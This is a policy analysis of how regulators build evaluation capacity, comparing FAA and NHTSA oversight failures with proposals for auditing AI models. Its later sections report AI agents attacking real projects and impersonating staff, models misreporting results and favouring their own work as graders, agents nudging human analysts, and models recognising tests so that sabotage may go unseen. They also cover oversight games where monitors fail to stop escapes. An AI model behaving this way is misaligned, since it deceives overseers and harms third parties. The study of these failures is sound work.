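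Boeing made MCAS much more powerful in March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane handled poorly close to a stall at low speed. The redesign let MCAS act at low speed as well as at high speed, and raised the most it could move the stabilizer from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Two senior managers approved the change on the morning of 30 March. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA office responsible for pilot training to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The office agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it.

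The FAA's test pilots knew about the new version of MCAS because they took part in flights that used it, but they did not tell the other offices. The office that oversaw Boeing learned of the change only after the first crash. Boeing says it told regulators about the wider operating range "on numerous occasions". That may be true, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans to include the change and had scattered its description of MCAS across several documents.

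The FAA itself originally intended to approve the two main safety analyses covering MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, but gave Boeing the authority to approve the corrected version. The FAA therefore gave up its own review of MCAS within a year of the redesign, and the officials responsible apparently did not know how much had changed.

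Boeing had not updated its safety assessment for low speeds, because it considered high speed more dangerous. It also assumed that several mistaken activations would be no worse than one, since the pilots would correct the plane each time. It expected them to react to a runaway stabilizer in about four seconds. But in a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". Several designees knew of this test but did not tell the FAA, because no rule specifically required them to. In December 2015, another designee asked whether the failure of a single sensor could trigger MCAS. Colleagues largely dismissed the question, and it never reached the FAA.

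After the first crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in the information Boeing had provided but no breach of the rules. The Department of Transportation's inspector general likewise concluded in February 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The rules did not cover everything that could go wrong. Similarly, an employee who checks an AI model against every item in a safety framework could miss a dangerous ability that the framework does not mention.

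### Staff, expertise, information and pressure

The shortage of staff probably helps explain why the FAA delegated so much. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the shortage might have left too few specialists on the project, and that MCAS would probably have been designed more safely if the FAA had been involved in certifying it. But extra engineers would have helped only if the FAA had assigned them to MCAS, which it did not regard as a priority.

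The office also lacked expertise, which doubling its staff would not necessarily have fixed. Boeing's worst mistakes concerned how pilots would respond to several alarms at once. The FAA had very few specialists in how people interact with machines, although the review linked most modern safety failures to that interaction. The agency could have hired more, but only if it had first recognised the need.

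The most direct explanation is that the FAA lacked information. It relied on Boeing to identify significant changes to the plane, and Boeing did not list MCAS, according to Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. The project produced 88 "issue papers", which the FAA uses to examine notable features, but none dealt specifically with MCAS. A larger staff would not have known about the 2012 simulator test without access to Boeing's internal records or a designee willing to call them. More money also would not have made the FAA's test pilots tell their colleagues about the redesign.

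In Boeing's November 2016 survey, 39% of the designees who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two former leaders of the 737 MAX programme told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that they did not consider this a significant problem.

FAA managers also overruled their own experts, so the agency made the wrong decision even though it had the expertise and the information. During certification of an earlier Boeing plane, the 787, an FAA engineer proposed enclosing its lithium batteries in a steel container. According to a former FAA engineer's testimony, managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's designees, who approved the batteries without one. In January 2013, batteries on two of the planes failed, causing fire and smoke. The FAA grounded the 787 and then required a steel container.

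In a later survey of the FAA's certification staff, 56% said that outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of those invited to take the wider survey replied, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply. But the Senate Commerce Committee also found that after the crashes, while the FAA was deciding whether the plane could fly again, Boeing improperly influenced the agency's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times.

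### Reform since the crashes

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which deals mostly with disclosure to the FAA and pressure on designees. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can operate important flight controls without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. The FAA must approve each new designee. Companies may not stop designees from talking to the agency, and a supervisor who interferes with their work can face a civil penalty. For the most critical systems on large aircraft, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates approval. This rule would have applied to the four-second assumption behind MCAS.

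The FAA was slower to improve its own oversight. In March 2019 it agreed to strengthen its supervision of companies with delegated powers by July, according to NDTV's *Need $1.8 Billion, 10,000 New Workers To Certify Alone* (2019). Almost two years later, the Department of Transportation OIG found that the FAA still did not focus this supervision on the greatest risks, and that Boeing's designees were not independent enough. Dowling's *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process* (2021) reports that the Boeing office then had 47 employees. That was only two more than the international review had counted.

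The FAA accepted all 14 of the audit's recommendations. It set target dates for 13 of them between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The inspector general still lists two as open. One would update the rule on adding new technology to old designs, and the other would improve procedures in the part of the FAA that assesses pilot training, which had agreed to remove MCAS from the manual.

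An expert committee that Congress created in the 2020 law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made its designees more independent of management, but that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and layoffs. The committee was finishing its work in January 2024 when a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Missing bolts caused the accident, a fault in manufacturing rather than design. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told senators that the agency had been "too hands off", and it put more inspectors in Boeing's factories.

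The FAA has nonetheless kept delegating checks to Boeing. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years. Since September 2025 it has let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates that clear individual 737 MAX and 787 planes to fly, a power it had withdrawn for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Boeing and the FAA issue these certificates in alternate weeks. This lets the agency regularly compare its own inspections with Boeing's, which it can do only because it still has inspectors able to do the work.

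### Private regulators for AI

A government that cannot hire enough AI evaluators could turn to private firms that the developers do not own. This would avoid the most obvious defect of Boeing's system, in which the company paid and promoted the people who checked its work. Private firms can also recruit faster than a government and pay more. But if they hired many of their evaluators from AISI and its counterparts, the total number of evaluators would grow by less than the number they hired.

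The best-known plan of this kind is *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who had earlier proposed government monitoring of AI with Jess Whittlestone. Under this plan:

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods will achieve those outcomes.
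3. The law requires each AI developer to buy regulation from one of them.
4. The private regulators write detailed rules, test the developers' systems and compete for customers.
5. The government audits the private regulators and takes away the licences of those that fail.

Competition gives a private regulator a reason to replace saturated tests, since one with better or cheaper methods can win more business. It also gives regulators a reason to be lenient, because developers choose which one regulates them. Hadfield and Clark expect the government to prevent this by holding regulators to the outcomes it requires.

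That works best for common harms. Suppose the government will accept a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, but one private regulator's methods leave a 5% chance. That regulator would still have a 60% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 90% for one that meets the standard. The government could therefore learn little from ten years without a catastrophe about which kind of regulator it had licensed.

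Aviation had this problem even with plentiful data. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, and Elwell still cited that record after both MAX crashes. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thinks this success made Boeing and the FAA complacent. A good safety record with older planes was poor evidence about a new one, and AI developers replace their models far more often than Boeing does its planes.

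### A clearinghouse for evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to create a federal clearinghouse between AI developers and private auditors. The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, oversee them, and fund their work with industry fees. It would also assign an auditor to each audit so that developers could not pick their own.

The proposal's main advantage over a regulatory market is that developers are assigned an auditor instead of choosing one. Suppose five firms each have an independent 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. An auditor assigned at random would have a 20% chance of missing it, but a developer that could go from firm to firm until one approved the model would have a 67% chance of getting it through. A regulatory market could reduce this danger by forbidding developers to switch firms during a review, but they could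 still start with the firm they expected to be most lenient.

| | Delegation at Boeing | Regulatory market | Clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the checks | The manufacturer's employees | A licensed private regulator | An accredited private auditor |
| Who chooses the checker | The manufacturer, now with FAA approval | The developer | The clearinghouse |
| Where the money comes from | The manufacturer | The developer, as a customer | Industry fees, through the clearinghouse |
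| What the public body must judge | The design and the designees' work | Outcomes and the regulators' methods | The auditors' competence and independence |

The Federation proposes optional fees, which would weaken the plan. A developer with something to hide could decline to join, and the clearinghouse might lose income if it became known for strict auditors. The user fees that fund drug review avoid this problem because they are compulsory. Developers might join if customers or insurers insisted on an accredited audit, but a model used only internally would not need customers.

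The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence and expertise of federal agencies, which makes private auditors more attractive. But a federal clearinghouse might face the same political pressure. An administration could protect a developer by choosing its auditor, without changing any test result. Assigning auditors at random from a published list of accredited firms would make that harder.

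The Federation also overstates how independent aircraft certification is when it cites the industry as an example for AI. Aircraft makers do face outside certification, but Boeing's employees were responsible for 87% of the certification tasks for the 737 MAX.

### What the government still needs to know

The officials who license or accredit private evaluators must be able to recognise a bad evaluation. Otherwise they may end up inspecting paperwork, as the FAA did. A 2015 audit found that the FAA's oversight of delegated companies often turned up minor clerical errors rather than threats to safety.

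The government can check private evaluators by giving them models in which it has planted faults. Suppose it prepares 20 such models and requires an evaluator to identify the fault in at least 18. An evaluator that finds 95% of such faults has about a 92% chance of passing, and one that finds only 70% has about a 4% chance. The government would therefore learn much more from these 20 trials than from ten years without a catastrophe. But it needs people who can build realistic faults, keep them secret and replace them once evaluators learn what to expect. This work takes much the same skills as evaluating a frontier model. An evaluator that finds planted faults may also still miss one that arose naturally.

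The public body also has to repeat some evaluations itself and follow the research closely enough to notice when accepted methods stop working. It would take part directly in national-security evaluations, as Stein and colleagues propose.

This does not necessarily take a large staff. If private firms employed 300 AI evaluators, a public body with 30 technical supervisors would have one for every ten, compared with one FAA employee for every 33 Boeing designees. At $350,000 each, the Institute for Progress's figure, the supervisors would cost $10.5 million a year. That is slightly more than the entire regular budget of the American centre for AI testing, which also has to pay for the centre's other work. If the private evaluators' salaries drew away the centre's best people, the government could become unable to judge whether the tests were any good, even though it had gained capacity to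 test models.

Private evaluation would also need rules like those Congress imposed after the crashes. While an evaluation is under way, a developer should have to disclose changes to the model, including new tools, and the results of its own tests. Evaluators should be free to take unresolved concerns straight to the government, even if their contract forbids it or their employer objects. Without such rules, an independent firm could carefully examine an early version of a model and never learn that the developer had since made it four times as powerful.

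## US car safety regulation and the shift to software

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car regulator, writes safety standards, and carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet them. Unlike the FAA, NHTSA does not approve designs in advance, but it looks for defects once the cars are on the road. If a carmaker refuses to recall a defective car, NHTSA can order a recall, but it may have to prove in court that the defect exists and poses an unreasonable risk.

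Most AI evaluators are in a similar position, because developers can release models without their permission. A regulator that doesn't approve products before release has to notice problems itself, so it depends heavily on its staff's skills. When carmakers replaced cables and levers with software, NHTSA had to look for faults that many of its investigators had not trained to find.

### The Toyota inquiry

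Toyota gave the 2002 Camry an electronic throttle, in which sensors, a motor and software replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the valve that controls engine power. Some owners then complained that their cars sped up on their own. In March 2004 NHTSA opened an investigation into the new system. It held technical meetings with Toyota's engineers, found no physical evidence of a fault and closed the case that July, according to NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011). Over the next five years, NHTSA received four more petitions to look again.

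In August 2009 a Lexus, which Toyota makes, accelerated out of control near San Diego and crashed, killing four people. Investigators concluded that a floor mat had trapped the pedal, and Toyota recalled nearly eight million vehicles for trapped or sticking pedals. But some witnesses at congressional hearings suspected the electronics, and some questioned whether NHTSA had the expertise to find an electronic defect. In March 2010 NHTSA asked NASA for help.

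NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) lists 33 engineers and scientists, including software specialists, experts on electromagnetic interference and a psychologist. They had unrestricted access to the throttle's design and source code. They searched more than 280,000 lines of code for anything that might open the throttle, and simulated faults on test benches and on six cars bought from owners who had complained. They also exposed the cars to much stronger electromagnetic interference than certification requires. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none sped up.

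The team found two ways the electronics could, in theory, open the throttle without recording a fault. Two particular electrical faults could occur together in the pedal sensors, or the software could malfunction without the monitoring system detecting it. The team found no evidence that either had happened on the road. But one complainant's pedal contained a tin whisker, a tiny growth of metal, which had caused a short circuit of the kind the two-fault scenario requires.

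Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood announced, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." NASA was more careful, writing that no reasonable amount of testing could prove such complex electronics free of errors, and that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system". Barnett and Thiergart make much the same point about tests of AI.

The Department of Transportation had hoped to finish the review by the end of August 2010, but published it in February 2011. Automotive Fleet reported that the review and a broader study by the National Academies were together expected to cost about $3 million, including the purchase of cars. NASA's share was expected to be about $1 million, slightly less than the cheapest thorough audit of an AI model in Stein and colleagues' survey.

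That figure probably understates the real cost. One of NASA's two agreements with NHTSA was only partly reimbursable, so NASA paid for some of the work. If all 33 people had worked full time for ten months at $350,000 a year, the study would have cost nearly $10 million, though they may have worked on it only part of the time. Borrowing experts is cheap largely because another institution has already paid to recruit and train them.

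### What borrowed experts can replace

NASA's findings generally supported NHTSA's 2004 conclusion, so NHTSA may have been right. But NHTSA had relied partly on Toyota's engineers to understand the system, and its conclusion did not settle the matter. NASA examined the electronics in far more depth and had a strong reputation.

Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy critical of NHTSA, complained that the agency had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to learn how it and NASA had reached their conclusions. NHTSA reissued its report that April with fewer redactions. An AI evaluator that borrows experts would also have to publish enough of their work for others to check it.

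Borrowed experts also cannot help until someone realises they are needed. NHTSA left it to individual investigators to ask their managers for help. Of 24 investigations into unintended acceleration since 2002, three used outside experts and six used the government's vehicle test centre. The files for the others do not show whether anyone considered seeking such help. An investigator who knows little about throttle software may not recognise a problem that calls for a software specialist.

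The National Academies study, published in 2012 by a committee of 16 experts, found that federal regulators often lacked the technical expertise to monitor and investigate problems with car electronics, according to Claims Journal (2012). It recommended that NHTSA learn more about how carmakers design safe electronics and how to investigate faults that may leave no physical trace. It also advised the agency to stay in close contact with outside specialists, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Report Tells U.S. Auto Safety Agency How to Keep Up*, and to develop a long-term strategy for overseeing electronics.

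A government with few AI experts could borrow them from AISI, much as NHTSA borrowed engineers from NASA, but AISI would find it harder to spare them. NASA could lend 33 people for a study of cars because it kept a large technical staff for other purposes, while AISI's much smaller technical staff already have frontier models to test. A study as long as NASA's would also be a problem, because an AI developer would probably replace its best model within ten months, whereas the Camry's throttle stayed much the same while NASA examined it.

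### The audits of the defects office

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation had 53 employees in 2011 and received about 40,000 complaints a year. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Process Improvements Are Needed for Identifying and Addressing Vehicle Safety Defects* (2011) found that the office had never assessed how many people it needed or what skills they should have, including in electronics, and that it had no formal training programme. From 2002 to 2009, its 23 investigators took a total of 30 courses directly related to car technology and crashes, and eight of them took none.

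The office's next big failure involved an ignition switch, not complicated software. General Motors had fitted some cars with a switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, shutting down the engine and disabling the air bags. The company began recalling the cars in February 2014, and investigators have linked the defect to more than 110 deaths. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) shows that the office had received information about the switch since 2003.

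In 2007 General Motors sent the office a Wisconsin state trooper's report on a fatal crash. The trooper had searched NHTSA's website, found five complaints about switches turning off, and concluded that the switch had probably kept the air bags from deploying. Two of the office's staff reviewed the report, but neither noted the link between the switch and the air bags. Officials later said they had been unsure when the air bags were supposed to deploy.

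The FAA did not know enough about MCAS, but NHTSA had the crucial evidence in its files, and more expertise might have helped its staff recognise it. Three of the people who screened air-bag cases had no training in air bags, and the staff who interpreted statistical tests had no training in statistics. When staff repeated one test on the same data, they got different results. The test's developer said this should not happen, but managers did not consider it a problem.

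The staff also had very little time. One employee read every incoming complaint, about 330 a day by 2014, and spent roughly half the day on other duties. That left less than 45 seconds per complaint in an eight-hour day. The screener set aside about 90% of them. Money could easily have paid for a second screener, but teaching the staff to connect a faulty switch with a failed air bag would have taken longer.

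After the 2011 audit, NHTSA agreed to act on all ten recommendations, though it agreed only partly on training. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Additional Efforts Are Needed to Ensure NHTSA's Full Implementation* (2016) found that NHTSA had properly carried out three of them and was applying six inconsistently. For example, it had created a checklist for documenting evidence but used it in only 4 of 42 files. It had also written a training plan but had not put it into effect.

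In 2015 the office budgeted about $170 per employee for training and related travel, while the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, budgeted about $4,500. Matching the Board for the office's staff of 53 would have cost about $230,000 more a year, less than a quarter of the expected price of NASA's study. The auditors put much of the blame on nobody being responsible for carrying out the training plan.

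Progress then sped up, and by November 2016 NHTSA had completed 12 of the 17 recommendations from the 2015 audit, including one on training, according to a letter from the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016). Four of the other five concerned data from carmakers that NHTSA thought too poor for the statistical tests the auditors wanted. A later audit, quoted in the Center for Auto Safety's *Department of Transportation Inspector General Audit of NHTSA Office of Defects Investigation*, found that the defects office had reorganised and modernised its data systems but still missed its deadlines for all five types of investigation examined.

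### How long the agency took to catch up

These dates give a rough estimate of the delay between a change in technology and a regulator's ability to judge it.

| Date | Step | Years after the 2002 Camry |
|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | NHTSA investigates the electronic throttle, with help from Toyota's engineers | 2 |
| February 2011 | NASA's independent study appears | 9 |
| April 2015 | NHTSA finishes assessing the staff and skills its defects office needs | 13 |
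| June 2016 | Auditors accept its training plan for the staff who screen for defects | 14 |

NHTSA therefore took about nine years to obtain an independent judgement from borrowed experts, and about fourteen to set up a basic system for building its own skills. The second delay was about six years if counted from March 2010, when NHTSA turned to NASA. These figures may be too low, because some Lexus cars had electronic throttles before 2002 and an accepted training plan does not prove that staff learned much. However, NHTSA had some expertise from the start, since an engineer with a graduate degree in electrical engineering made its first assessment of the Camry in 2003.

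A six-year delay would be disastrous for an AI evaluator, since roughly that much time separates GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, from GPT-6.2 Astra. But AISI and its counterparts recruit AI specialists from the outset, and much of NHTSA's delay came from neglect rather than the time people need to learn. NHTSA completed a workforce assessment three and a half years after an audit called for it, and a better-run agency could have done it in months. Its experience is therefore more a warning about poor management than a reason to expect similar delays in AI evaluation.

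### Automated driving

NHTSA's next technical challenge was software that drives the car. In 2023, the agency set up a division for the safety of vehicle automation. Just Auto reports that NHTSA as a whole grew by 30% under President Biden, to about 800 employees.

The agency lost some of this new expertise in February 2025, when the Trump administration cut staff across the government. Laing (2025), in *U.S. auto safety agency that's probing Tesla cuts 4% of staff*, reported a 4% cut, while Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff at agency* reported a loss of 70 to 80 people, or about 10%. The figures are probably compatible, because the larger one includes people who took buyouts. The agency reportedly fired about 30 people, which is roughly 4% of a staff of 800.

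Engadget also reported that half of a small team overseeing self-driving cars had gone. According to EVMagz, which cites the Financial Times, the firings fell disproportionately on automation specialists, many of whom were still on probation. Recent recruits are often the easiest to dismiss, but when an agency is just starting to learn about a technology, they also hold its newest expertise. A cut of a few per cent of staff can therefore remove a much larger share of the skills the agency needs most. AI evaluators are particularly exposed because nearly all their staff are recent recruits.

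Elon Musk, who led the cost-cutting group behind the firings, also runs Tesla. NHTSA was then investigating 2.4 million Tesla cars with the company's "full self-driving" software after four collisions, one fatal. Musk had a clear conflict of interest, though this doesn't show that he meant to weaken the investigation. The agency said it had kept its critical positions and would enforce the law on all manufacturers. It still had more staff than before Biden took office.

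NHTSA requires Tesla and other companies that use self-driving technology to report crash data, according to Fortune (2025). This gives the agency a source of evidence that requires fewer specialists on its own staff. The companies pay most of the cost of collecting the data, and NHTSA can look for patterns across many more miles of driving than it could test itself. Tesla has criticised the requirement, and in 2025 safety advocates feared that the government would drop it.

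NHTSA's older system for collecting safety data from carmakers let them submit vague or incomplete reports. Carmakers had to sort problems into 24 broad categories, although a car may have more than 15,000 parts. Some avoided the word "fire" and wrote "strange odor" instead. One carmaker left out about 1,700 claims of death or injury. NHTSA staff had asked it about inconsistencies in late 2011 or early 2012, but the agency took no enforcement action until the carmaker admitted the omission in October 2014. The agency had the power to inspect carmakers' records but had never used it, and the head of the defects office said the agency relied on the "honor system".

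Publicity can also distort complaint counts. NHTSA received 71% of a decade's complaints about unintended acceleration in Toyotas after the October 2009 recall, and many concerned old incidents. A regulator that only counted complaints would have thought the cars had become far more dangerous. Reports of AI incidents would probably also surge after a well-known accident, so an agency would need staff who could determine whether the increase reflected a new danger or more attention to an existing one.

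Governments could require AI developers to report incidents such as agents breaking out of their test environments. This would cost much less than building tests, and would reveal behaviour that evaluators had not thought to look for. But reporting, like a regulatory market, works best for common harms. The first report of a model helping with a biological weapon might come only after a catastrophe, so reporting cannot replace testing before release.

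## Using AI to evaluate AI, and what tests cannot yet show

Testing a model before its release takes a lot of skilled labour, and AI can now do some of it. If AI made each evaluator productive enough, a public body could keep up without budget increases that few legislatures would approve. In the growth condition, AI help raises P, the yearly growth in evaluation per pound.

### Where AI saves labour

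Evaluators write test tasks, run them, read the transcripts (records of what the model wrote and did) and grade the results. AI could speed up all of these steps, some more than others. In the invented example below, it cuts the staff time for running tests and reading transcripts by 90%, but only halves the time for writing tasks and grading results, which take more judgement.

| Work | Staff hours without AI | Staff hours with AI |
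|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks | 40 | 20 |
| Running tests | 20 | 2 |
| Reading transcripts | 20 | 2 |
| Grading results | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 34 |

Each hour of work now produces 2.9 times as much evaluation. If the cost of adequate evaluation doubled every year and the budget stayed flat, that gain would offset the increase for about nineteen months. Further gains would have to come mostly from faster writing and grading, which take 30 of the remaining 34 hours. Even if running tests and reading transcripts took no staff time, output would rise by only another 13%.

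Evaluators have published little about how many hours AI saves them. The best evidence comes from transcript reviews, and it shows how much AI can review rather than how much time it saves. After its models had acted on the live internet during tests, Anthropic searched its records for similar incidents. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. At one minute each, a person would have needed about 77 working years. Nobody would have paid for that, so AI made a new check possible rather than reducing the cost of an existing one. AISI did something similar on a smaller scale after its own incident in July, scanning about 40,000 old transcripts containing nearly four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

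Anthropic's scan found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. This is only weak evidence that the scan works, because a scan that caught only half of such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time. If people reread 300 of the transcripts Claude had cleared and found nothing, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% were bad, but that could still leave nearly 92,000 bad transcripts among 9.2 million. Anthropic could learn more by planting a few hundred fake incidents among the transcripts and counting how many Claude found.

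AI is less dependable at designing and running tests. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In a test for dangerous abilities, the same mistake could make a dangerous model look safe. The models the paper tested could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments, which is a large part of designing tests.

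Someone also has to supervise the agents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in October 2026, agents in an evaluation involving another company, Trajectory Labs, probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff. The agents reached no private data, but an evaluator that cut its supervision by 90% would be taking a considerable risk.

### Why testing the newest model stays expensive

The price of AI help is falling fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

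At that rate, an evaluator that spends $1 million this year on having AI read transcripts could buy the same quality of reading for about $77,000 next year. But testing the newest model doesn't get cheaper at the same rate, because the 13-fold fall applies to a fixed level of performance, and the newest model has usually just reached a higher one. Its developer has few rivals at that level, and Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium. This may be why the price falls by 66% a quarter at first but by only 32% a quarter two years later. An evaluator working to a release date cannot wait for the price to fall. The developer may give it free access, but then the size of the test depends on how much access the developer gives.

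The cost of running a benchmark can vary greatly between models. For a benchmark of 91 office tasks, The Decoder reports costs from about $0.04 a task for DeepSeek V4 Flash to over $31 for Claude Fable 5. Attempting every task once would cost less than $4 with the first model and more than $2,800 with the second. A year later, another model may match Fable 5 for a thirteenth of the price, but by then the evaluator will need to test Fable 5's successors.

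New models are sometimes cheaper than the ones they replace. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, costs considerably less than Fable 5.1. But harder tests use more tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy used about 29 times as many tokens as AISI had allowed per run in its February estimate of hacking ability. Even if the price per token had halved since February, the longer run would have cost nearly fifteen times as much.

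Another drawback of the 13-fold saving is that an evaluator using AI as an assistant gets all of it only by keeping the assistant at the same level of ability. The models under test continue to improve, so before long a weak model is judging a much stronger one.

### Can a weaker model judge a stronger one?

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several, including self-critique and debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge.

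Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well oversight holds up as the gap in ability grows. They treated it as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and a system trying to evade it, called the Houdini. They had language models play both roles against each other and gave each model a separate rating for each role, much like a chess rating. The ratings predict the result:

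chance that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) ÷ 400))

A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten, as it does on the American centre's scale for comparing models. A Guard rated 400 points below the Houdini therefore wins one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with a general rating of each model, based on people's preferences between chatbots' answers. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once extra ability no longer helps. Oversight gets easier as both sides improve if this line is steeper for overseeing than for evading, and harder if it is less steep.

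The pattern was better in debate, where more capable judges did better but more capable debaters were no better at persuading the judge. In a game about hidden flaws in computer code, stronger models improved more as attackers than as inspectors. This was because they were more likely to write flawed code that still worked, not because they disguised the flaws any better.

Engels and colleagues also calculated whether evaluators could oversee a much stronger system in several steps. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with a 90% chance each would both succeed only 81% of the time. The table gives the estimated chance of success, using the best number of steps, when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

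| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding a liar in a group | 13.5% |
| Finding hidden flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Preventing an escape in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The result for debate is worse than it looks, because success falls towards 50% as the gap grows, and a judge could achieve that by guessing.

Real oversight could do better or worse than these figures. The models deceived only because the researchers told them to, and the researchers assumed that the two debaters would not collude to fool the judge. The code was also simpler than in real attacks, which can spread across many files. But the games left out some advantages that real evaluators have, such as repeating a test with changes and, if the developer allows it, examining the model's internal workings. The results still give evaluators a good reason to use graders close in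 ability to the models under test, even though this gives up much of the 13-fold saving.

### Who grades the answers?

The most capable grader available is often the model under test or a closely related model. Epoch's trials suggest this is a problem. In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, with one attempt at each and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the trial because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

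No model met Epoch's standard in the November trial. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of automatically scored benchmarks. Grading by hand revealed a 17-point difference that the cheaper automatic scoring had missed.

Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. If Epoch had let them do the grading, it might have concluded that they had reached or passed the human standard. In a safety test, the same bias could cause a false alarm if a model exaggerated how useful its answers would be to a criminal, or hide a danger if it had to judge whether its own conduct was acceptable.

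More capable graders may not solve this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce the bias and sometimes made it worse. Using another developer's model as the grader would reduce the bias but might not eliminate it, because a grader may also favour models trained on its output.

An evaluator can measure the bias by grading a random sample by hand. If it has 1,000 answers and each takes an hour to grade, checking only 100 would save 900 hours. But it would have to repeat the check for each new model, because the bias may change. Some evaluators still pay people to do all the grading. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators judge every piece of work in its Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete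 freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent's rate has risen from 2.5% at launch to 15.8%, and a biased grader would make that figure hard to trust.

Keeping a person in charge of AI-run analysis may not be enough either. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with an AI agent that researchers had set to favour a randomly chosen option. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Because it was picked at random, they can't simply have been recognising good advice.

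A public evaluator that uses a developer's AI agent to analyse its tests could therefore lose some independence without noticing. Staff can reduce this risk by deciding what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous results before they ask the agent for advice.

### Tests that a model may recognise

Even a perfect grader can only judge the behaviour a model shows during a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), AISI placed four models in a simulated AI company as research assistants to see whether they would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage. AISI also examined two aspects of evaluation awareness: whether a model suggests unprompted that it might be in a test, and whether it can tell a test from real use when asked. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 suggested this less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both could tell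 the difference when asked. A model that never mentions a test may therefore still have recognised it.

AISI calls the results encouraging but warns that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, which the tests might not catch.

Those models are now about a year old, and results from newer ones are harder to interpret. When AISI replayed the scenario in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. The drop in attacks may reflect better behaviour or only a better ability to recognise tests.

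Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a model would sabotage research given the opportunity. The test catches such a model 90% of the time if the model does not recognise that it is being tested, and never if it does. A harmless model always passes.

| How often a harmful model recognises the test | Chance that it passes | Chance that a model that passed is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 1.1% |
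| Half the time | 55% | 5.8% |
| 80% of the time | 82% | 8.4% |
| Always | 100% | 10% |

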